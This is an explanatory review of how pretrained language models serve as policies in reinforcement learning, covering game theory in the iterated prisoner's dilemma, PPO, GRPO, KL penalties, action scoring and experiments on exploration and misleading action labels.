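# Large language models as policies in reinforcement learning environments: pretrained knowledge, planning and theory of mind

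## What a policy is, and what it means to start from a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what happens, and changes how it acts to collect more of them. For most of the field's history, the agent started with no knowledge, usually as a neural network with random weights, and learned everything from reward. Many researchers now start with a large language model, a network that has already learned to predict text from writing that covers mazes, card games, bargaining and most other things people do.

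Reinforcement learning and language models can also be combined in other ways. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts 24 studies by which technology supported the other. In some, reinforcement learning improved a language model's answers. In others, a language model wrote the reward function or set the goals for a separate agent. Language models that pick the actions themselves make up one small branch of the tree.

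### Agent, environment, policy

At each step, an agent in a maze sees the stretch of corridor ahead (its observation) and goes forward, left or right (its action). Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. One run from entrance to exit is an episode. The observation usually shows only part of the situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent may see the same view of a door in many places in a maze, each requiring a different move, so it often needs some memory of how it got there.

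What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Murphy's examples, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This small difference is enough to make a learner prefer the shorter path. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

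A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The rule is usually probabilistic. At a junction in a maze, for example, the agent might go right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. A table could hold the whole policy for a tiny maze. For anything bigger, a neural network takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each action. Learning then means adjusting the network's weights to increase the expected return.

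### When the environment contains other agents

If a second agent enters the maze and the exit door admits only one at a time, the first agent's reward depends on what the second one does. The standard description of such a situation is a Markov game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent has its own policy, and its expected return depends on every agent's policy.

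To any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. This isn't a problem if their policies stay fixed, because the agent then just faces a more complicated maze. If the others are also learning, the environment changes as they learn, so a move that earned a high reward last week can earn a low one now, even though the corridors are the same. A naive learner still treats the others as fixed. The alternative is to choose actions for their effect on what another agent learns, which is called opponent shaping.

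### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the work on learning agents with mixed motives uses one small game, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models using the payoffs below. The row player's points come first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
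| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Other researchers use different numbers (Piche and colleagues give a lone defector 5), but the order of the payoffs stays the same. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Two players who each look after themselves therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing course alone, and it is the only one in a single round.

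In the iterated game the same two players meet again and again, and a policy can depend on what happened before. Three simple policies come up constantly:

- Always defect and always cooperate do what their names suggest, whatever the other player does.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move.

Over 20 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 60 points each and two constant defectors earn 20 each. A constant defector earns 80 points against a constant cooperator, who earns none. Against tit-for-tat, the same defector wins only 23 to 19, because it gains an advantage only in the first round. Tit-for-tat came first in both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but its reputation has since declined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025)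 reports that it finished fourteenth of fifty in the later tournament that most closely copied Axelrod's.

Repeating the game creates new equilibria. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability p, and the other player uses tit-for-tat. On average, always cooperating then earns 3/(1−p), always defecting earns 4 + p/(1−p), and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 4/(1−p²). No other strategy can beat the best of these three, because tit-for-tat responds only to one's last move. At p = 0.9 the totals are 30, 13 and about 21. Cooperation does at least as well as the other two when p is at least one third, so tit-for-tat is then a best response to itself. Constant defection is still a best response to itself too, and a theorem about repeated games shows that any frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always, occurs in some equilibrium. We therefore cannot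 predict from theory alone which outcome a pair of learners will reach. Where they start may well matter, which is one reason to care about what a language model does before any training.

If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because their choices can't affect any later rounds. Knowing that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. Under strict assumptions about what the players know of each other's rationality, constant defection is the only solution that holds at every point of the game. People do not play that way except in the final few rounds. The argument also applies less to the language-model experiments than their fixed lengths (20 rounds for Garcia Segura and colleagues, 10 for Piche and colleagues) might suggest. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' study, an ordinary learner sees only the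 rules and the moves of the previous round, so it cannot save a defection for round 20. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training with fixed and random lengths.

### Blank-slate agents and pretrained policies

A blank-slate agent enters this game with random weights. It takes in a few numbers that encode the last moves and outputs two probabilities, usually close to even. "Cooperate" is just the experimenter's label for one of them. The agent starts with no information about the game, tit-for-tat or other players, and has to learn all of it from reward over many episodes.

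Given any stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the text describes the game and asks for the answer "C" or "D", the probabilities of those two tokens already make up a policy. Garcia Segura and colleagues use their model this way, with one token for each move. A policy whose starting weights come from a language model is a pretrained policy, and the probabilities it gives to actions before any training in the environment are its prior.

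That prior has more than one source. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Murphy classes this as behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded behaviour, which in this case is people's writing. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, such as how the prisoner's dilemma works, what mazes look like and how people react to a broken promise, but it does not reliably teach the model to answer questions. Given the rules of a game, a purely pretrained model might write another exam question instead of an answer, since texts of that kind often continue that way.

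Developers address this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on prompts paired with good responses. The model then tends to do what the prompt asks. A round of reinforcement learning on human preferences often follows. Garcia Segura and colleagues picked an instruction-tuned model because such models are more goal-directed. Piche and colleagues credit these later stages with the "human-like social norms" that language models bring to a game. If that is right, a model's readiness to cooperate reflects its developer's training choices at least as much as it reflects human writing in general, and one should be careful about treating it as a property of all language models.

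Prior knowledge also makes experiments harder to interpret. A language model that plays tit-for-tat may have learned the strategy in pretraining, whereas an agent trained from scratch must have learned it in the environment. Piche and colleagues assume that the prisoner's dilemma is in their models' training data, so they leave out its name and call the two moves A and B, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

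A model can learn something about other minds from text. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs (including false ones), wants and intentions to others, and to expect them to act accordingly. Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting another agent correctly, from functional theory of mind, which is acting well given what that agent believes or will do.

### Two ways for behaviour to change

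Suppose a language model cooperates in round 4, the other player defects, and the model defects in round 5. Its weights may not have changed, because the same network can give different probabilities once the prompt includes the defection. This is in-context adaptation, and it is lost when the prompt is cleared. A frozen model, whose weights never change in the environment, can adapt a good deal this way. Piche and colleagues prompted a frozen model to play tit-for-tat, and in the prisoner's dilemma it roughly did.

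A weight update changes the network itself, so it outlasts the prompt and can alter the response to every input, including inputs absent from training. In the experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the prompt changes each round to include the latest moves, while an ordinary learner's weights change only after a whole episode of 20 rounds.

Blank-slate agents with a memory can also react to recent events without any change to their weights. Language models can adapt over a wider range, since a sentence of instructions can give them a strategy that a blank-slate agent would need many episodes to find. This makes it awkward to play against such a model, because a sudden change in its moves does not reveal whether its weights or only its context changed, and only a change to the weights will persist after a fresh start.

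### How training moves a policy

Most of the training in this field uses policy gradients. The agent plays, and the algorithm then nudges the weights so that actions which turned out well become more probable and actions which turned out badly become less so. For each action taken, the nudge is proportional to

A × ∇ log π(action | observation)

The first factor, A, is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the policy does on average from the same situation. The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The update raises the action's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

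In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose the other player cooperates with probability q, whatever the agent does. In one round, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 3q + 1. An agent that cooperates half the time averages 3q + 0.5, so for any q, defection has an advantage of +0.5 and cooperation one of −0.5. Each update therefore moves the policy towards defection. Against tit-for-tat, the advantage of defection can be negative. A single defection gains one point now but loses three in the next round, when the agent returns to cooperation and the other player retaliates. With γ = 0.9, the net change is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. The same algorithm can thus learn to cooperate with a player who reciprocates and to defect against one who does not. When two agents begin learning together, neither may be reciprocating yet. Piche and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks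 trained as naive learners tended to end in constant defection.

Nobody knows the true average, so the algorithm has to estimate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Garcia Segura and colleagues use, trains an extra output of the network to predict the return. Piche and colleagues instead play a group of games from the same random seed and compare each game's return with the mean of the others. If four games return 30, 24, 22 and 20, the mean of the last three is 22, so the first game's advantage is 30 − 22 = 8.

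Training a pretrained policy often includes an added penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of the original model. Garcia Segura and colleagues use one, whereas Piche and colleagues set it to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and keep it very small in their other games. When a trained model still resembles its starting point, this penalty may be part of the reason.

Even a small language model has billions of weights, and training all of them takes a lot of memory and computation. Low-rank adapters avoid this by keeping each large weight matrix fixed and adding to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. A matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 holds 4 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 2 for it holds 2 × (2,000 + 2,000) = 8,000. Garcia Segura and colleagues use rank 2, and Piche and colleagues use rank 32. One of the thin matrices normally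 starts at zero, so that training begins exactly at the pretrained policy. Adapters also take up little storage, which lets Piche and colleagues keep many earlier versions of an agent as opponents for self-play, the training of an agent against copies of itself. An agent with a trained adapter is not a frozen model, even though the original matrices stay fixed, because its parameters have changed and the change remains when the prompt is empty.

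## How a language model is turned into a policy

To use a language model as a policy, a researcher writes a program that translates between the tokens the model predicts and the single legal action the environment requires. Choices in that program affect how the agent plays, even when the model's weights stay the same.

### From observation to prompt

At each step, the program describes the agent's observation in words, adds the goal and the available actions, and passes this prompt to the model. It then gets an action from the model, executes it in the environment and adds the result to the next prompt. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) uses BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions about objects. The paper's program turns the agent's limited view of the grid into sentences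 and lists six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle.

The researcher decides how much of the past stays in the prompt, and this limits how far a frozen model can adapt. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) keep the task and all earlier actions and results, whereas the ordinary learner of Garcia Segura and colleagues is given only the previous round.

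Wording also affects how likely the model is to choose an action. In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play Overcooked, a cooking game. They found that writing an action as "pick up tomato" instead of "pick up the tomato" makes the last word extremely improbable, since well-edited text would include the article. Mentioning an ingredient in the prompt makes actions that name it more likely. The prior over actions therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

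### Scoring the legal actions

One way to obtain an action is to compute how likely the model is to write each legal one. For an action a made of tokens w₁ to w_N, given the prompt s, the probability is a product:

P(a | s) = P(w₁ | s) × P(w₂ | s, w₁) × … × P(w_N | s, w₁, …, w_N−1)

The program rescales these products to sum to 1 over the legal actions and samples an action from the resulting distribution, so the agent can never make an illegal move.

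Longer actions tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Suppose one action is a single token with probability 0.30, and another has three tokens with probability 0.6 each. The longer action scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. After the two scores are rescaled to sum to 1, the short action gets 0.58 and the long one 0.42, although each token of the long action is twice as likely as the short action's single token.

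TWOSOME, the method of Tan and colleagues, corrects for length. Its first version, token normalisation, divides the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens, N, which is the same as taking the Nth root of the product. The long action now scores 0.6 and the other 0.30, so their shares become 0.67 and 0.33.

This correction can overcompensate. Their model splits "chop" into the tokens "ch" and "op". The first usually has a probability below 20%, but once the model has written it, "op" follows with a probability of 90–99%. With 0.15 and 0.95, for example, the product is 0.14. Taking the square root raises this to 0.38, just because the vocabulary happens to split the word. Word normalisation avoids this by dividing by the number of words, which leaves "chop" at 0.14.

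Tan and colleagues compared the variants on two Overcooked tasks and two tasks in a simulated household, with three training runs each. The agent learned the best policy in all four tasks with word normalisation. Without normalisation, it learned quickly at first, but its performance then fell sharply in three of the four tasks. Token normalisation slowed learning in the cooking tasks.

Scoring takes a lot of compute because the model has to process every legal action at every step. It also requires the model's probabilities. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Monte Carlo* that developers of closed models generally do not provide these in full, so researchers who study such models need another way to get actions from them.

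### Other ways to obtain an action

The simplest alternative is to let the model write an answer and then extract an action from it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses simple rules to map each answer to an executable action. An action's probability is then the total probability of all the answers that map to it.

Without such a mapping, the answer may be an illegal move. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, in a chess competition. They had the same model write programs that check each proposed move and prompt the model again, with a warning, if the move is illegal. The programs prevented every illegal move in tests on 145 text games. With them, the small model won 56% of its two-player games against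 the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. A model may therefore do poorly on a game benchmark more because it makes illegal moves than because its strategy is weak.

A researcher can also attach a new output layer to the model, called an action head, with one output per action. The agent then needs only a single pass through the network to choose an action, however many actions there are. But the new layer starts with random weights, so the agent loses the probabilities the pretrained model assigned to the actions and keeps only the model's internal representation of the prompt. Carta and colleagues preferred scoring partly because it uses the pretrained output layer.

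Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text becomes part of the input for choosing an action. This often helps. Lou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's average reward on 16 one-player games was 0.635 without reasoning and 0.844 with a lot of it. But a model can reason correctly and still not act on its reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B on problems where an agent must find out by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it then chose the best-looking option it had already tried when it should have explored. Training a smaller version on its own reasoning, with rewards for its results, made it explore more.

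Finally, the model can write a program that plays the game. The program is then the policy, and the language model is not used during play. The best programs that Lou and colleagues obtained from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.870 on the same 16 games, slightly above GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and cost almost nothing to run.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) applied this approach to social dilemmas. In Cleanup, one of these dilemmas, ten agents collect apples, which grow only if some agents sacrifice some of their own reward to clean a river. A frozen model wrote a policy in Python, received the results and revised its code three times. The best set-up, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned the group 2.75 points per step, while a simple agent that learned from reward alone earned −0.16. All ten agents ran the same program, which had access to the whole state of the game, so the result is evidence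 of skill at dividing up work but little evidence of how a model would treat a rival.

### Reward minus a penalty for leaving the prior

The penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π₀, enters the training objective as follows:

J(π) = E[return] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions the new policy takes, so it is zero when the two policies are the same. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

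For a single decision, let Q(a) be the expected return after action a. The best policy is then

π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for Q(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second can never be above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

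In a game where defection earns 1 point more than cooperation, a model might start out cooperating with probability 0.9 and defecting with probability 0.1. Training with a KL penalty of weight β divides the initial 9-to-1 odds of cooperation by exp(1/β). At β = 1 the divisor is 2.72, and the probability of cooperation falls to about 0.77. At β = 0.25 the divisor is 54.6, and the probability falls to about 0.14. The two actions end up equally likely at β ≈ 0.46.

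A fully trained model can thus keep cooperating most of the time in a game where defection always earns a higher reward. A model whose prior gave both actions equal probability, trained on the same rewards at β = 1, would cooperate with probability 0.27. The final behaviour alone does not show how much came from the reward and how much from the prior.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(Q/β) acts as the likelihood, and the trained policy is the posterior. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whatever earns the most reward. They regard this collapse as a serious flaw when the aim is to produce varied, fluent text. It matters less in a game, where one often wants the best move every time.

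The Bayesian reading is useful in practice because one can sample from a posterior without training the model. Yan and colleagues sample several actions from a frozen model and choose one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where a separate network estimates Q. They prove that the distribution of the chosen action approaches the formula above as the number of sampled actions grows. Hwang and colleagues apply a similar method to whole episodes of a closed model. They run several copies in parallel, periodically dropping those that a separate network rates poorly and duplicating the promising ones.

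The formula describes where training would end if it reached the optimum and Q stayed fixed. Q changes during training if the co-player is also learning. Training also often stops before it reaches the optimum, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that stopping early often gives much the same result as an explicit penalty when both end at the same distance from the starting model. Even with β at zero, the prior influences which actions the agent tries.

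### Proximal policy optimisation

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to get several updates out of each batch of experience without wrecking the policy. It works as follows:

1. The current policy plays a batch of episodes, and the program records the probability of each action taken.
2. The algorithm estimates the advantage A of each action by comparing what happened with the return that its value function predicted.
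3. For each recorded action, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the updated policy to its recorded probability. The ratio starts at 1.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A). The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits, which are 0.8 and 1.2 for the common choice ε = 0.2.
5. After a few passes over the batch, the algorithm discards it, and the updated policy plays a new one.

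In the earlier example, the model cooperates with probability 0.9 in a single round where defection earns one point more, so defection has an advantage of +0.9 and cooperation one of −0.1. The recorded defections push the probability of defection up from 0.10 only until it reaches 0.12, where the ratio is 1.2. The recorded cooperations push the probability of cooperation down until it reaches 0.72, where the ratio is 0.8, and after that this batch has no further effect.

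Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of these limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping keeps the policy close to the one that played the latest batch, but over many batches the policy can still move far from the pretrained model, so clipping doesn't replace the KL penalty described in the previous section.

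Carta et al. and Tan et al. estimate the value function with a small network attached to the language model. Other developers train a second model about as large as the policy, which takes a lot of memory.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a value function. Like the method of Piche and colleagues, it compares several attempts at the same problem:

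1. The current policy produces a group of attempts from the same starting prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question.
2. A reward function scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Every token that the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage.
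5. The algorithm updates the weights with PPO's clipped objective, usually minus a KL penalty for leaving a reference model.

If one attempt out of four succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

Some of the text in an interactive episode comes from the environment. *CriticSearch* (2025) trains an agent that uses a search engine and leaves the search results out of the update, so that the model learns only from its own tokens. Giving every move in an episode the same advantage is a crude way to assign credit. If the agent loses a game, a good early move gets the same negative advantage as the blunder that lost it.

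Another weakness is that when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term then changes the weights. The agent therefore learns nothing about the task from a group in which every attempt fails.

### What a prior does to exploration

Suppose an environment offers six actions at each step and gives a reward only for one particular sequence of five. An agent that chooses uniformly at random finds that sequence with probability (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 7,776. If a pretrained policy gives each correct action a probability of 0.6, the agent succeeds with probability 0.6⁵, or about 1 in 13. The pretrained policy makes the search about 600 times shorter, even though it gives wrong actions a total probability of 0.4 at each step.

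In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study this effect in general. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the starting model. If the target always plays the correct sequence, the coefficient is about 13 for the pretrained policy above and 7,776 for the random one. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the number of samples an algorithm must draw from the model, and therefore its computation, grows at least in proportion to this coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on β. The amount of reward data it needs does not have to grow in the same way, because an algorithm can choose carefully which responses to test.

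Tan and colleagues' language-model agent learned the best policy in the two Overcooked tasks from 10,000 and 80,000 samples. A small network trained from scratch with PPO settled on a worse policy, and on the harder task it needed more than 500,000 steps to do so. Tan and colleagues add that training the small network still takes far less time and computation, because each step of a language model requires so much more computation.

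A prior can also make success less likely. Suppose the pretrained policy gives four of the five correct steps a probability of 0.6 but the fifth only 0.001, perhaps because the environment breaks a rule that holds almost everywhere in the training text. The chance of success is then 0.6⁴ × 0.001, or about 1 in 7,700, and the policy loses its whole advantage over random play. A KL penalty makes this worse. At β = 0.25, an action with a prior probability of 0.001 that earns one point more than any other reaches a probability of only 0.05, even when the penalized objective is fully optimized.

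In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this case with small language models trained from scratch on millions of puzzle games written as text. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a switch from key to hammer, then trained the models with GRPO without a KL penalty. When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it made up 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, training cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because choosing the key kept earning rewards.

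Whether a run learned the switch depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. A run had an even chance of learning it with about 35 such groups, as estimated before training. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared only once in 232 decisions. For a fixed number of attempts, larger groups did worse, since a second success in the same group adds little. These were tiny models in an artificial world, so the figure of 35 may not apply to other models or environments, but the mechanism follows from how GRPO computes advantages.

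Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model new abilities or only makes those it already has more reliable. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a middle position, in which training mostly sharpens existing abilities but may add new behaviour near the limit of the model's competence. Zhai and colleagues trained an agent to answer questions that require two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. Out of 100 questions, the trained agent solved five that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the starting model had solved. This is weak evidence, because on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, each model also solved three that the other did not. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses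 a stricter test and finds that some problems the starting model could not solve in 256 attempts become solvable during training. But a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail 256 in a row about 77% of the time, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

If the right action is too rare to find by chance, researchers can make it more likely before relying on reinforcement learning alone. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a little guidance from a teacher on selected problems, so that some attempts in a group succeed and the advantages are no longer all zero. In a game, listing the action in the prompt can have a similar effect, so some experimenters give small models a menu of options.

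## Controlled experiments on what pretraining adds and where it misleads

To find out what pretraining adds, researchers train agents on the same task from different starting weights. An agent that starts from a language model may learn faster because it has knowledge of the world, because it has learned to process sequences in general, or because its weights are easier to train than random ones. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 partly separate these explanations. Later work examines what happens when the prior is wrong, or when a model has the right information but doesn't act on it.

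### Grid worlds and households

Carta and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in BabyAI, the grid world described in words. They trained Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, on a mix of tasks such as going to a named object or finding the key that fits a locked door. Each room contained eight irrelevant objects. They ran the training for 1.5 million steps and repeated it four times.

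The pretrained model succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. Another version kept only the pretrained embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and started the rest of the network from random weights. That version and a much smaller network designed for text games were both still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. A PPO agent that saw the grid as symbols instead of sentences almost reached 40%.

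The version with random weights also differed from the pretrained model in having new action heads. These can't fully explain its failure, because Flan-T5 with random weights also failed when it scored the words of each action instead. A fairer objection is that an agent without pretraining has to learn English as well as navigation in this environment. The agent that saw symbols didn't have to learn English and still learned much more slowly, though it was also a different network.

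Some results suggest that the pretrained model uses knowledge of what words mean. When Carta and colleagues added useless actions such as "sleep" and "think" to a navigation task, the pretrained model learned just as fast as before, while the other agents slowed down. Its advantage seems to have come more from improving quickly than from playing well at the start. Before training, it succeeded only 7% of the time on a task that required picking up two objects in order, against 5% for random actions.

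The model's learned skill carried over to some changes of wording but not others. New nouns made no difference, while invented names such as "faze dax" lowered success by 13%. Replacing the action names with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", lowered it by 87%. In French, the trained model reached its goal 2% of the time on a task where random actions succeed 30% of the time. The skill apparently depended on the six English commands used in training.

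Carta and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation. After 400,000 steps on the navigation task, the model trained on reward succeeded 82% of the time. The same model trained instead to copy a program that never fails succeeded 73% of the time. With invented object names, the success rates fell to 74% and 63%.

In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, an early language model, as the starting point for an agent in VirtualHome, a simulated household. They trained the agent to imitate a planning program. Some test goals combined familiar objects in new ways. For example, the training goals included plates and fridges, but not putting a plate in the fridge. On these new tasks, the agent's completion rate was 43.6% higher than that of the baseline methods.

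Only part of this gain came from the pretrained weights. When Li and colleagues trained the same network from random weights, its success rate dropped by 11.2%. Compressing each observation into a single vector, so that the network no longer received a sequence, also made the network much worse at new tasks. But replacing the sentences with an arbitrary code made little difference once there was enough training data. An agent that reads such a code can't be relying on the meaning of words like "fridge" in its input, which suggests that pretraining had given the network some more general ability to handle sequences.

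### Wikipedia and simulated robots

*Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) used tasks with no language in them. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without acting in the environment. The agent in this study was a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from a sequence of states, actions and the total reward still to come. Users get good behaviour from it by setting a high total reward as the target.

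Reid and colleagues trained a small transformer on Wikipedia for six hours and then on recorded movements of three simulated robots. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100, it averaged 78.3, compared with 74.7 for a Decision Transformer trained from random weights. GPT-2 reached 80.1. Pretraining also cut the time needed to train one of the robots to walk from 3 hours and 14 minutes to 43 minutes. A transformer pretrained on the pixels of images scored only 3.7, so not every kind of pretraining helped. Reid and colleagues foresaw a future in which "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL".

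One explanation was that the networks had learned from text how to use context. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) examined the networks' internal representations and found some support for this.

A larger test made it less likely that pretraining on Wikipedia helps because of its language content. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared Wikipedia with meaningless data from a Markov chain, a random process in which each symbol depends only on the one before. It used 12 sets of recordings and 20 training runs on each, up from three runs in the study by Reid and colleagues. The average score was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the Markov chain. Even pretraining on symbols drawn independently at random gave 71.3.

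Wikipedia's advantage had shrunk to 2.2 points, less than the typical spread of about 5 points between runs. This may be partly because the larger test used scores from the end of training, whereas Reid and colleagues reported the best score during training. Pretraining on random data also helped a plain non-transformer network, raising its average from 78.0 to 84.9. The researchers doubt that any useful features carry over from such data, and suspect that pretraining on it just makes later training smoother.

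For robot control, pretraining on text seems to help mostly by giving optimisation a better starting point. That explanation is harder to believe for BabyAI, where the observations are in English and the pretrained model reached 90% while the nearly blank one stayed below 20%. Measuring how much of that difference comes from knowledge would require pretraining Flan-T5 on random sequences too.

### When the labels are wrong

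If a pretrained policy uses the meanings of words, misleading words should make it perform worse. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested this by changing only the names of the actions while keeping the weights and rewards fixed.

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. It has to divide its choices between exploring (trying options to learn about them) and exploiting (choosing the best one found so far). Austin and colleagues used three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points on average. In a farming version, the options were fields labeled with random strings, ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest") or other descriptions. When the ranks were misleading, the worst field was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest".

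The table shows regret, the reward an agent lost by not always choosing the best field. Regret is 0 if the agent always picks the best field and 1 if it always picks the worst. The rewards had no noise in this condition, so an agent could find the best field by trying each one once.

| Model | Random strings | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
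| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Choosing at random would give a regret of 0.5, so misleading labels made two of the models worse than random. These models kept choosing the field called "Highest" and rarely found out that another was better. Gemini nearly matched UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm whose regret was 0.15 regardless of the labels. But Gemini's regret rose to 0.56 when the options were clothes to recommend and their labels were misleading.

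When Austin and colleagues changed the rewards to −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more and the labels also had less influence. This is irrational in a bandit, where only the differences between rewards matter, but a negative score in ordinary text usually means something has gone wrong. Adding a constant to every payoff may therefore change how a language model plays, even though the game is the same. The effect of labels is also a good reason to call the moves of a prisoner's dilemma A and B, as the study of social strategies described earlier does.

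### Too little exploration

Language models can explore too little even when nothing in the prompt misleads them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* studied this in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model made 50 choices in each of 64 bandits, with its earlier choices and rewards in the prompt.

With 10 options, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average, and the two larger models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 25%. The models rarely tried anything new after about 10 choices because they had settled on the best option so far, which the study calls greediness. With 20 options, the largest models tried 45%.

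Greedy play can help when there are few choices relative to the number of options. In the bandits with 20 options, the larger models did better than the standard algorithm, which spends its first 20 of 50 choices trying each option once and has little time left to benefit from what it learned. With 10 options, the horizon is long enough for that exploration to help, and the models' greediness reduced their reward.

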